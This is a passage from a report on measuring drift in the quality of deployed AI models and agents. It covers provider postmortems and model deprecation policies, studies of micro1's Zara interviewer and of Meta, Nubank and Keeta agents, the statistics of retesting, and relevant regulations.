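The announcement probably refers to the work in OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the same day. OpenAI had changed how it distributes requests among its servers. It had also used Sol to rewrite kernels, the programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chips, and says this cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Finally, it had improved its speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the main model checks them. A better small model made token generation more than 15% more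 efficient.

Changes like these could in principle lower quality. Load balancing made Anthropic's routing fault worse, and new kernels can alter how numbers round. But OpenAI reports no loss of quality. It says that preserving the model's intelligence was part of the goal and that it invested in tools for checking the kernels. It doesn't date the individual changes, so there is no evidence that any of them was made between July 26 and July 27.

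The ARC-AGI-3 post also came out on the same day, but its settings cannot explain the drop, because they matter when a model works through many steps and each GardenBench test is a single question without tools.

GardenBench's later results are also evidence against a lasting decline, because Sol's August average was within about two points of its July record. The researchers may have revised some tests after the trial, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The trial has only two days of results after the peak and none after the announcement. There is no good evidence here that OpenAI's changes made Sol worse, and the case is much weaker than either of Anthropic's.

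A documented change to the model came a week later. From August 6, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a new version in ChatGPT and to the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI said in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that it made the change to provide more reliable facts and more focused answers. Paying users also got a slider to set how much the model thinks. Someone who tried Sol in ChatGPT later that month and then bought Codex to use the same model would have received a different version from the one they tried.

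### Complaints from users

In both of Anthropic's incidents, users noticed a problem before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic says the 2026 repairs were possible because people sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Users collectively try far more tasks and ways of working than any benchmark covers, including leaving a session open during a lunch break.

Complaints also produce false alarms, and the two postmortems can't show how many, because a wave of complaints without a fault rarely leads to a published report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a serious fault in 5% of weeks, and that complaints surge in 80% of the weeks with a fault and 10% of the weeks without one. Out of 1,000 weeks, 40 would have a surge and a fault, and 95 would have a surge and no fault. Only about 30% of surges would coincide with a fault, so a surge alone would be a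 poor reason to switch providers. But that is still six times the 5% rate across all weeks, so a surge would be a good reason to run a test.

A complaint can be stronger evidence when it is specific. Bad luck or rising expectations can explain a general sense that a model has become less intelligent much more easily than they can explain Thai characters in an English answer. The general complaint can still be correct, as it was when users described the lower effort setting that way.

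In *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes Sol behaving differently on July 14 and 15. According to the user, the model still wrote long, orderly explanations but attributed effects to the latest change without checking whether they predated it. The account is careful and may be accurate, but it came two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and two days of use isn't enough to distinguish a changed model from a run of bad answers or harder questions.

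Researchers outside the company face the same difficulty. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts on several Claude models through the web interface. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed a check for safe encoding. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change to the infrastructure. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some identical prompts passed on one run and failed on another, so ordinary randomness could easily explain the difference. They list randomness among the possible causes of such changes, along with new model weights, different safety policies and a different serving system, and say that customers cannot tell these apart unless the provider discloses more.

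### Causes and frequencies

A postmortem is valuable mainly because it can establish which of those causes was at work. Anthropic could compare server records with release dates, undo a change and see whether the fault went away. Outsiders can check parts of the account. For example, Anthropic published code that reproduces the precision problem behind its old workaround and quoted the instruction that hurt coding. Outsiders have to take other parts on trust, including the share of misrouted requests and the statement that the API was unaffected in 2026.

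Users often suspect companies of quietly weakening a model to save money. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower effort setting is consistent with those statements only because it changed how much the model reasoned by default and not the model itself, a difference many users would not have cared about.

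Postmortems are a poor guide to how often quality drops. Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail, and did so for the 2025 faults because they were so broad and complex. Both of its reports also began with complaints, so they probably miss faults too small or too scattered to attract many. Some companies acknowledge problems less formally. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, from the minor news source AI Scroll, reports that OpenAI admitted to quality problems with GPT-5.5 after the model launched and users complained about slow reasoning and broken compaction.

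Most changes may get no public explanation. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about the changes they suspected, none of the providers explained them. Many of those changes may have been harmless. If the shop compared providers by counting their published incidents, it could penalize the company that was most open about its faults.

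## Records of agents in commercial use

A company that uses an agent can see how well the agent does real work from week to week, which neither the provider nor an outside tester can see directly. Few companies publish records of this. The most detailed record from 2026 is about Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed Zara from March to August 2026. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), so one of the study's authors works for the company it examines.

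### An AI job interviewer

Zara adapts its questions to the job and to the candidate's answers. One model handles the live conversation, and another does the reasoning and calls tools. micro1's records imply that Zara held between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week during the study.

Human reviewers watched recordings of 2,611 interviews, in 14 batches about two weeks apart, and filled in a checklist with nine categories, such as conversation structure, delays before replies, and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. The main score is the average of the nine category scores. Zhang and Esposito call it reliability, but it measures average quality rather than consistency. They report it in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews.

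Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped session. Zhang and Esposito combined the reviews with daily counts of support tickets from May onwards and with a log of changes to Zara's code, which shows three releases, on April 12, July 16 and July 29.

### How a stricter reviewer hid an improvement

Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until May 21, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. Within the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The two reviewers scored different recordings, so this comparison assumes that their interviews were equally hard on average.

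The raw average score hardly changed over the study, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. The table breaks down the change between the last batch before B joined and the last complete batch.

| Source of the change, May 9 to August 10 | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Better interviews, measured on reviewer A's scale | +0.48 |
| B's share of the reviews rising from zero to 43%, multiplied by −0.79 | −0.34 |
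| Raw average | +0.13 |

(The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Over the whole study, the score rose by 0.53 standard deviations after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for reviewers and smoothed out noise between batches. Someone at micro1 who looked only at the raw averages would have missed most of this improvement. The trend in reviewer A's scores alone, which needs no adjustment, was slightly steeper than the adjusted trend (0.124 a month compared with 0.102).

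A recording's score depended much more on who reviewed it than on when the interview took place. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and differences between batches and reviewers together explained 16.2%.

No single correction would make B's scores comparable with A's. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on delays but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures less often than A. The two agreed best about events, such as a frozen picture, and worst about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. (Replacing an AI judge with a newer version can shift scores in the same way.)

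### Reviewers whose standards change

The adjustment also assumes that each reviewer's standards stayed the same. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches they shared, with no clear trend. That is more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.015). A shift in both reviewers' standards would be harder to detect, because if both had grown more lenient, the scores would look the same as if Zara had improved.

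Reviewers of AI-written code may have become more lenient with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during the period and the study had no direct measure of code quality, so better code may explain part of the rise. micro1's reviewers worked from a detailed checklist, which probably limits such changes but cannot rule them out.

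The same uncertainty affects public records of how often projects accept agents' work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Devin's acceptance rate rose by an average of 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, while the other four agents showed no consistent trend. New features made up a growing share of Devin's work, and projects accept them less often than documentation, so easier tasks probably don't explain the rise. Devin may have improved, its users may have learned what to ask for, or reviewers may have come to trust it.

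Acceptance of agents' pull requests also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make programs run faster. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these, while projects that had accepted more than 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the code was associated with as large a difference. A coding agent's acceptance rate could therefore rise because more of its pull requests went to projects that readily accept them.

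### Measures that disagreed

Zara's estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. This rate did not track the main score. Around the April release, the main score rose by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points, so Zara seems to have improved on the checklist as a whole but failed badly more often. The recording system may have caused some of these failures. Most critical failures were problems with sound and picture, and engineers later found that a candidate who reconnected could trigger a second recording that overwrote the first.

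A checklist can also miss a serious decline. micro1 had reviewers score an unreleased test version of Zara. Their overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in the weeks before the decline to 3.9 at its worst, but the nine category scores barely moved. Zhang and Esposito conclude that the reviewers noticed something the checklist did not cover. In the live version, the overall impression showed no clear trend even as the main score rose.

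### How long an evaluation stays useful

To estimate how quickly an evaluation goes out of date, Zhang and Esposito model Zara's true score as a random walk. Each week, a random movement up or down adds to the level of the week before. The model uses two variances:

- P is the uncertainty about the score just after the last evaluation.
- q is the variance of one week's movement.

Variances of independent movements add up, so after s weeks without a new evaluation the variance of the forecast is P + qs. The typical error is the square root of this. If D is the size of a change the company cares about, the typical error reaches D when P + qs = D², which gives

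s = (D² − P) / q.

For Zara, the estimated standard deviation of a week's movement is 0.086, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. P is about 0.003. Zhang and Esposito set D at 0.20, the change in the main score around the April release, which was the largest around any of the three. The result is

s = (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks.

The 0.086 figure excludes changes that coincided with releases, because micro1 knows when those happen. It covers only changes that micro1 could not have identified from its own change log.

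An evaluation loses value gradually. After five weeks, if the movements follow a normal distribution, there is about a one-in-three chance that the true score differs from the forecast by more than 0.20 in either direction. The five-week figure depends strongly on D, the size of change the company cares about, because the formula squares it. With the other figures unchanged, a company that cared about changes of 0.10 would get about one week, and one that cared only about changes of 0.40 would get about 21 weeks. The 0.20 is uncertain because it comes from comparing only two batches before the release with two after it.

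The estimate of q is even less certain, because it rests on only 14 batches. The 95% interval for the weekly movement is 0.041 to 0.180, which corresponds to a range for s of 21 weeks down to one. The table shows how the estimate changes when the model allows jumps of any size in the score at certain dates and excludes them from q.

| Free jumps allowed | Weekly movement | 95% interval | Weeks until the typical error reaches 0.20 |
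|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.041 to 0.142 | About 6 |
| At the three releases | 0.086 | 0.041 to 0.180 | About 5 |
| At the releases and in late May | 0 | 0 to 0.151 | No limit |

Without the change in late May, the best estimate is that Zara did not drift between releases. But the upper end of that interval, 0.151, would still give less than two weeks. The data fit both an agent that changes only in occasional jumps and one that changes quickly and constantly.

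A company relying on an old score has a slightly worse guide every week if the agent changes in a random walk. If the agent changes in jumps, the score stays accurate until the next jump and can then suddenly be badly wrong. Zara's main score seems to have moved mostly in jumps, so the five weeks are better treated as a rough warning than as a measured rate of decay.

### The unexplained step in late May

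The largest shift in the adjusted score was a rise of 0.34 standard deviations between the batches of May 21 and June 1, about seven weeks after the most recent release. Zhang and Esposito list three possible sources of movement between releases:

- micro1 may have changed Zara without logging it. The change log covers the code repository but leaves out settings and prompts stored elsewhere.
- The vendor may have updated a model behind its fixed version name, which Zhang and Esposito could not rule out.
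- The candidates may have changed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and from June fewer applicants came through referrals.

The data cannot separate these explanations. The recordings carried no information about the job or the candidate, so Zhang and Esposito could not compare similar interviews before and after the step. The April release might also have taken several batches to show its full effect.

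The reviewer adjustment may have exaggerated the step a little. B's scores were only 0.53 standard deviations below A's in the June 1 batch, but the adjustment used the average gap of 0.79. Since B scored about half of that batch, this raised the batch's adjusted score by about 0.13, compared with about 0.06 for the batch before. But the step is probably not just an artefact of the reviewers, because much of the improvement around that time was in conversation structure, on which A and B almost agreed.

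### Support tickets

Support tickets offer a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May 5 to September 17, the number of interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical problems. The absolute number rose slightly, but the number of other technical tickets and the estimated number of interviews both grew faster.

The fall is consistent with the rise in Zara's scores, but it is weaker evidence for the months when reviewers were scoring interviews. Through the end of August, the decline is 8% a month relative to technical tickets and about 4% relative to the number of interviews, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. Tickets also count only the candidates who complain, and the change in how candidates found micro1 may have affected how readily they complained. The ticket data begin after the April release, so they can't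 help explain the rise in critical failures that spring.

### A shorter test for an analytics agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes work at Meta on an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Developers kept changing the agent, and its main benchmark of 519 questions takes about three hours to run, so they wanted to know whether fewer questions would give nearly the same score.

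The study used 574 past runs of the benchmark from a 52-day period. She and Lin set up their methods on the 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested them on the 287 from the last 24. To build a fixed subset of 200 questions, they estimated each question's difficulty from the early runs, sorted the questions from easiest to hardest, divided the list into 200 roughly equal groups and took a question from the middle of each. They also tried adaptive testing, which uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question.

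| Method, using 200 questions | Average error in the estimated full score, in points |
|---|---|
| Random questions | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset | 1.40 |
| Adaptive testing | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing was the most accurate, but the developers adopted fixed subsets because they are simpler to run. In a fixed subset, all the questions can run at the same time, and developers can compare answers to the same questions across versions.

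The subset also worked for other agents. She and Lin applied it unchanged to 299 runs from five other families of agents, which used different scaffolds, tools and model settings. Its average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions. Results varied between families, and in one with 51 runs, the subset ranked the runs less accurately than random questions did.

This is evidence that a test can transfer from one agent to another, not that an agent's reliability transfers. Each new agent still had to answer the 200 questions, and its answers were used to estimate how it would have scored on all 519 at that time. If an agent's success rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, a good subset would have shown the fall only after it happened.

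Another of She and Lin's methods reused a question's usual outcome from the previous seven days if that outcome had been stable, and ran only the remaining questions. The strictest version reused outcomes only for the 18% of benchmark questions that had given the same result in every recent run. Its average error was still 0.81 points, equivalent to about four questions. Leaving out a random 23% of the questions gave a smaller error, 0.69 points. Even results less than a week old were therefore an imperfect guide to the next run, although some of those runs may have tested deliberate changes to the agent.

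An average error of 1.4 points is small, but it could hide a small decline. She and Lin did not test how often the subset would miss a decline or raise a false alarm. They recommend running the full benchmark periodically and recalibrating after major changes to the agent.

### What two companies can show

The records from micro1 and Meta show that measured quality can change between logged releases and that a short test can stay accurate for several weeks, but they do not show how fast quality typically drifts. Zara depends on live audio, video and candidates' internet connections, so the shop has little reason to expect its text-based refund agent to change at the same rate. Both studies come from people with inside access, and companies may be more willing to publish when an agent has improved or a method has worked.

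Neither record tests whether an agent's benchmark score predicts how well it does real work months later, which is the prediction the shop most wants to make. Zhang and Esposito measured live interviews but did not compare them with an earlier benchmark score. She and Lin compared short benchmarks with a full benchmark but did not check either against how well the agent served its users. A direct test would need both a benchmark score and later work results for the same agent.

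### Evidence from other companies

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares test results with customer scores for several versions of an agent that handles questions about card deliveries at the bank Nubank. Versions that failed fewer tests generally got better scores from customers. The two best reduced test failures by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the customer score by 37 points compared with the first version. Another version barely improved on either measure.

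This is useful evidence that a company's own tests can predict which version customers will prefer. But the versions differed greatly. The first could only look up general information or transfer the customer to a person, while later ones could track a card and send a replacement. A test that distinguishes those versions might not detect the smaller changes a provider makes under the same name. Because the comparison is between versions, it also does not show how long one version's score remains valid.

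Switching to a better model can disrupt an existing agent. In a planned upgrade at Nubank, Gupta and colleagues replaced an agent's GPT-4.1 model with GPT-5, and the agent stopped looking up customer data before replying unless its instructions explicitly told it to. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe T-Tech's customer-support agent. They trained its model themselves, partly to avoid depending on an outside provider. For eight days they randomly assigned customers to the agent or to an older scripted bot. They then monitored the agent in regular use, which allows a comparison between the controlled trial and later use.

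| Measure for the new agent | Eight-day trial | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 80.8% | 84.4% to 87.8%, by week |
| Average customer rating | 4.38 | 4.08 to 4.10, by week |
| Reviewed conversations with an error | 9.3% | 12.1% |

The agent closed more conversations by itself after launch, but customers rated it lower and reviewers found errors more often. Used alone, the share of conversations closed without a human would therefore have given too favourable a picture. The rise in errors could be chance. The trial's review covered only 747 conversations across both groups, so if half of them were the agent's, the 95% margin of error on its 9.3% error rate would be about three points. Stoianov and colleagues also warn that the customers and the reviewed samples may have differed between the two periods, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show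 whether the agent itself changed.

Running two agents at the same time can remove some of this uncertainty. The food-delivery service Keeta, part of the Chinese company Meituan, did this while replacing GPT-5.4 with its own model in a customer-service agent. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six successive versions of that model. In each period, some customers got the new model and others got GPT-5.4. The first version's satisfaction rate was 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's, and the sixth's was 1.7 points above.

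Engineers also changed the scaffold during the project, but each change applied to both models at once. If a change helped or hurt both equally, it would not affect the difference between them. The same applies to a holiday rush or a change in the mix of customers. micro1 had no such comparison, so a change in its candidates could be mistaken for a change in Zara.

The method can mislead if a new scaffold suits one model better than the other, as happened in the benchmark experiments. The gap could also have narrowed because GPT-5.4, a commercial model that Keeta did not control, got worse. However, Jiang and colleagues also ran every version on the same 559 simulated cases, and the share of inspected cases with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. This is evidence that Keeta's own model improved, but it does not show how much of the change in customer satisfaction that improvement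 explains.

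## Fixed versions, repeat testing and expiry dates for evidence

If a score goes out of date when the agent changes, the shop could try to keep the agent fixed. The shop controls its own scaffold and instructions, and it can call a fixed version of the model. But the provider decides how long that version stays available and what else may change around it.

### What providers promise

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reviews the public policies and contracts of six companies that serve models. Every contract allowed the company to change or end the service, and none guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. Notice periods for retiring a model appear mainly in documentation, which the companies can edit at any time.

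| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name meant to stay fixed | Dated snapshot | Full model ID, with or without a date | "Stable" model name |
| Minimum notice before retirement | 6 months | 60 days | None stated |
| Calls after retirement | Fail | Fail | Fail or go to a newer model |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires generally available models, three months for specialized versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. It gave six months for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Facchini found no stated reason for GPT-4.1's shorter period, and reports that the French developer Mistral also gave one of its models three months instead of the promised six.

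Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets the 60-day minimum notice for retiring a model. The minimum was six months in an older version of the policy. Actual notice has shortened too, from six months for Claude Sonnet 3 in 2025 to two months for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which retired on November 30, 2026. However, Anthropic also publishes an earliest likely retirement date for most current models, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. Other hosts set their own retirement dates; Microsoft's, for example, is 18 months after a model's launch.

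Google says its stable models "usually don't change", while its "latest" aliases switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. But on October 8, 2026, Google began redirecting calls for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash for general use. It has also redirected calls for Gemini 2.5 Pro since December 1, with a month's notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Calls for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will be redirected from December 15. A year earlier, Google's *Gemini deprecations* described a shutdown as turning the model off completely.

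Rerouting keeps the shop's software running, but it also makes the change easy to miss. The shop would find out immediately if calls to a retired model failed. When those calls go to another model instead, the agent continues to issue refunds, and the shop may not notice that the March score came from a different model.

Even a model that hasn't been retired can behave differently under the same name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights and configuration behind each name won't change, but the guarantee doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the logic for choosing words. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an update to this infrastructure. According to Facchini, OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

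### When an audit stops describing its model

Facchini argues that evidence from an audit expires when the provider changes the model or how it is delivered. Facchini calls the change version drift if the trained model stays the same but is delivered differently, for example with new safety filters or default settings. It is product drift if the provider replaces or removes the model behind a product name.

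1. Competition on capability and cost gives providers reasons to retrain, redirect and retire models.
2. Providers make these decisions alone.
3. Each change alters what a call to the model's name returns.
4. The old audit no longer describes the model in use, but nothing in its results reveals this.

Facchini repeated a bias audit in which language models read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. In September 2025, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 favoured founders from elite universities by 0.47 standard deviations. A year later, the same snapshot, given identical prompts, favoured them by 0.37, and five weeks after that by 0.38.

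The audit measured nine such effects, including those of gender and origin. Together, they changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). The client software did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it served it.

Replacing a model with its successor could also change where the bias appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor, tested a year later, funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

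Still, every model favoured elite founders in all 16 runs of the main pitch. Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to the whole class of models while the evidence belongs to one model on one date. The paper therefore recommends auditing a class of models instead of a single one, recording which version produced each reply, and repeating the audit when a model changes instead of at fixed intervals. (Facchini developed the theory after the first two rounds of data, so those results illustrate it more than they test it.)

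These proposals only partly suit the shop. Testing a class of models could support a general claim, for example that agents copy mistakes from their memory, but it would not show that one agent handles 90% of refunds correctly. A version record would reveal rerouting if it named the model that answered, but it might miss a change in how that model was served. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while its recorded version stayed the same, but the test was repeated only once, so the rise could be ordinary variation.

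Retesting only after announcements also misses changes the provider doesn't announce. The shop's score therefore needs a latest expiry date as well as a list of events that would end it sooner. The rough five-week estimate for the AI interviewer Zara shows how soon that date might come, but the shop would have to make its own estimate.

### Testing before an update

Chishti and colleagues propose a way for customers to check updates before adopting them. It has three components.

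- A production contract sets measurable requirements for the system.
- A regression suite reruns tests to catch things that used to work. It groups them by risk, so that an improvement in one area cannot hide a failure in another.
- A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and holds the update back for review if any group falls short.

Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data and never violate a security rule. The shop might set the same three kinds of requirement for refund amounts, valid tool calls and compliance with the returns policy.

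In a small trial with seven Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that database and authentication code stayed fairly stable from one model to another, while tasks that required structured data varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Either could break a program that reads the output. But they generated the responses by hand, chose their thresholds by intuition, and did not measure how many real failures a gate would prevent or how many false alarms it would raise.

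False alarms could be common. Suppose the shop's agent handles 97% of refunds correctly, and its contract requires more than 95 successes in 100 independent runs. The agent would fail this test about 18% of the time even if it hadn't changed. A short test that requires zero violations can instead miss a real problem, because 25 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 11%.

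The gate can block only changes that the shop is free to refuse. If the provider has already rerouted the calls or altered its servers, the same tests can reveal a problem, but the shop cannot use them to keep the old system in place.

### How many trials a retest needs

Suppose the agent succeeded 90% of the time in March and the shop wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the usual approximation for the number of independent trials at each date is

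n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these success rates, n is about 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or 680. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more trials, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Fall from 90% to | Trials needed at each date |
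|---|---|
| 80% | About 200 |
| 85% | About 680 |
| 88% | About 3,800 |

If the shop ran fewer than about 280 independent trials in March, the March score would be too uncertain for it to detect the five-point fall with 80% power, however many trials it ran in September.

**Paired tasks.** The shop can reduce the number by using the same tasks at both dates and comparing the results task by task. Tasks with the same result both times then add little noise. If b is the share of tasks that passed in March and failed in September, and c is the share that did the reverse, the number of tasks needed is about

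7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

| Passed, then failed | Failed, then passed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 8.5% | About 680 |
| 8% | 3% | About 340 |
| 6% | 1% | About 210 |

All three rows show the same fall, from 90% to 85%. In the first row, a task's March result is unrelated to its September result, so pairing results by task does not help.

Real tasks probably fall in between. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) ran agents built on three GPT-5.6 models twice on each of 87 command-line tasks. For each model, the agent succeeded in exactly one of the two runs on 16 to 19 tasks. Given the agents' success rates, that number would have been roughly 32 to 42 if the two results for each task had been unrelated. Pairing would therefore cut the number of tasks needed by about half, at least for agents and tasks like these.

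**Repeated runs.** Running 68 tasks ten times each gives 680 runs, but not 680 independent trials. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the runs are worth about

total runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent trials. Agarwal and Jain's figures imply a correlation of about 0.5. At that level, the shop's 680 runs would be worth about 124 independent trials for estimating success across the whole task family.

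Using the same 68 tasks in March and September cancels out their lasting differences in difficulty, but not differences in how a change affects them. If an update breaks refunds to gift cards, all ten runs of a gift-card task may fail together, and the shop has still learned about only one task.

Agarwal and Jain therefore average the attempts at each task and treat the tasks as the sample. In one of their experiments, a 25-point difference across 14 tasks was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.061). The choice of sample changed the result in Facchini's audit, where the fall in GPT-4.1's preference for elite founders was significant when the analysis counted all 5,400 calls at each date separately (p = 0.029), but not when it used the 36 founder names as the sample (p = 0.585).

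### What a fixed version costs

A fixed version keeps its faults as well as its strengths. A company that froze its copy of Claude Code in early April 2026 could have kept the caching bug after Anthropic repaired it. A company that stays on a fixed model also misses improvements, such as those Nubank's customers saw after the bank moved its agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

A model's retirement can then force several changes at once. OpenAI recommends replacing its April 2025 model, GPT-4.1, with GPT-6 Luna. According to Releasebot, customers moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash also face stricter checks on tool calls and lose some settings. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any temperature setting, so the shop could not repeat a March test at temperature zero with that version.

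Customers may have little time to adapt before an old version of an agent is shut down. On September 17, 2026, Google released a version of its ready-made Antigravity agent with renamed file tools and fields, and scheduled the old version's shutdown for October 5. Customers who ran the tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt.

The shop can learn most about a replacement by running it alongside the old version while the old version still works, as Keeta did when it replaced GPT-5.4. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI's models, by testing GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, other changes over a year also affect the comparison.

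If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would control when the model was updated or retired. It would also be responsible for finding serving faults, such as the broken template that stopped Kimi K2 from calling tools.

An unchanged agent may still do worse in September if the shop's returns policy or its customers' requests have changed. An exact repeat of the March test would miss this because it would still use the March policy and customers. The shop needs the old tasks to detect changes in the agent and a sample of current requests to check whether the agent still suits the work.

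### Legal duties after a change

In regulated software, a change in an LLM feature's behaviour can undermine an earlier approval. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats this instability as a separate category of risk.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes on the market. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its seller specified and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A business that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the seller's duties.

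The shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but an interviewer like Zara probably would be if a company used it in the EU, because recruitment is on the Act's list. The seller of a high-risk system must also monitor it throughout its lifetime. But Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that the seller gets from someone else, so the seller could have to reassess a change it didn't know about.

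US rules for medical devices also depend on the effect of a change. A manufacturer generally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI devices, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the possible risks. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new application.

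Such a plan resembles Chishti and colleagues' gate, with a regulator reviewing the pass marks. It works best when the manufacturer controls the updates. A manufacturer that relies on a hosted model would struggle to follow it if the provider could change the model without warning.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets a time limit instead. It requires an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini points out that this assumes the tool behaves much the same all year. Eight weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash was released, a hiring tool built on it would have been using a different model.
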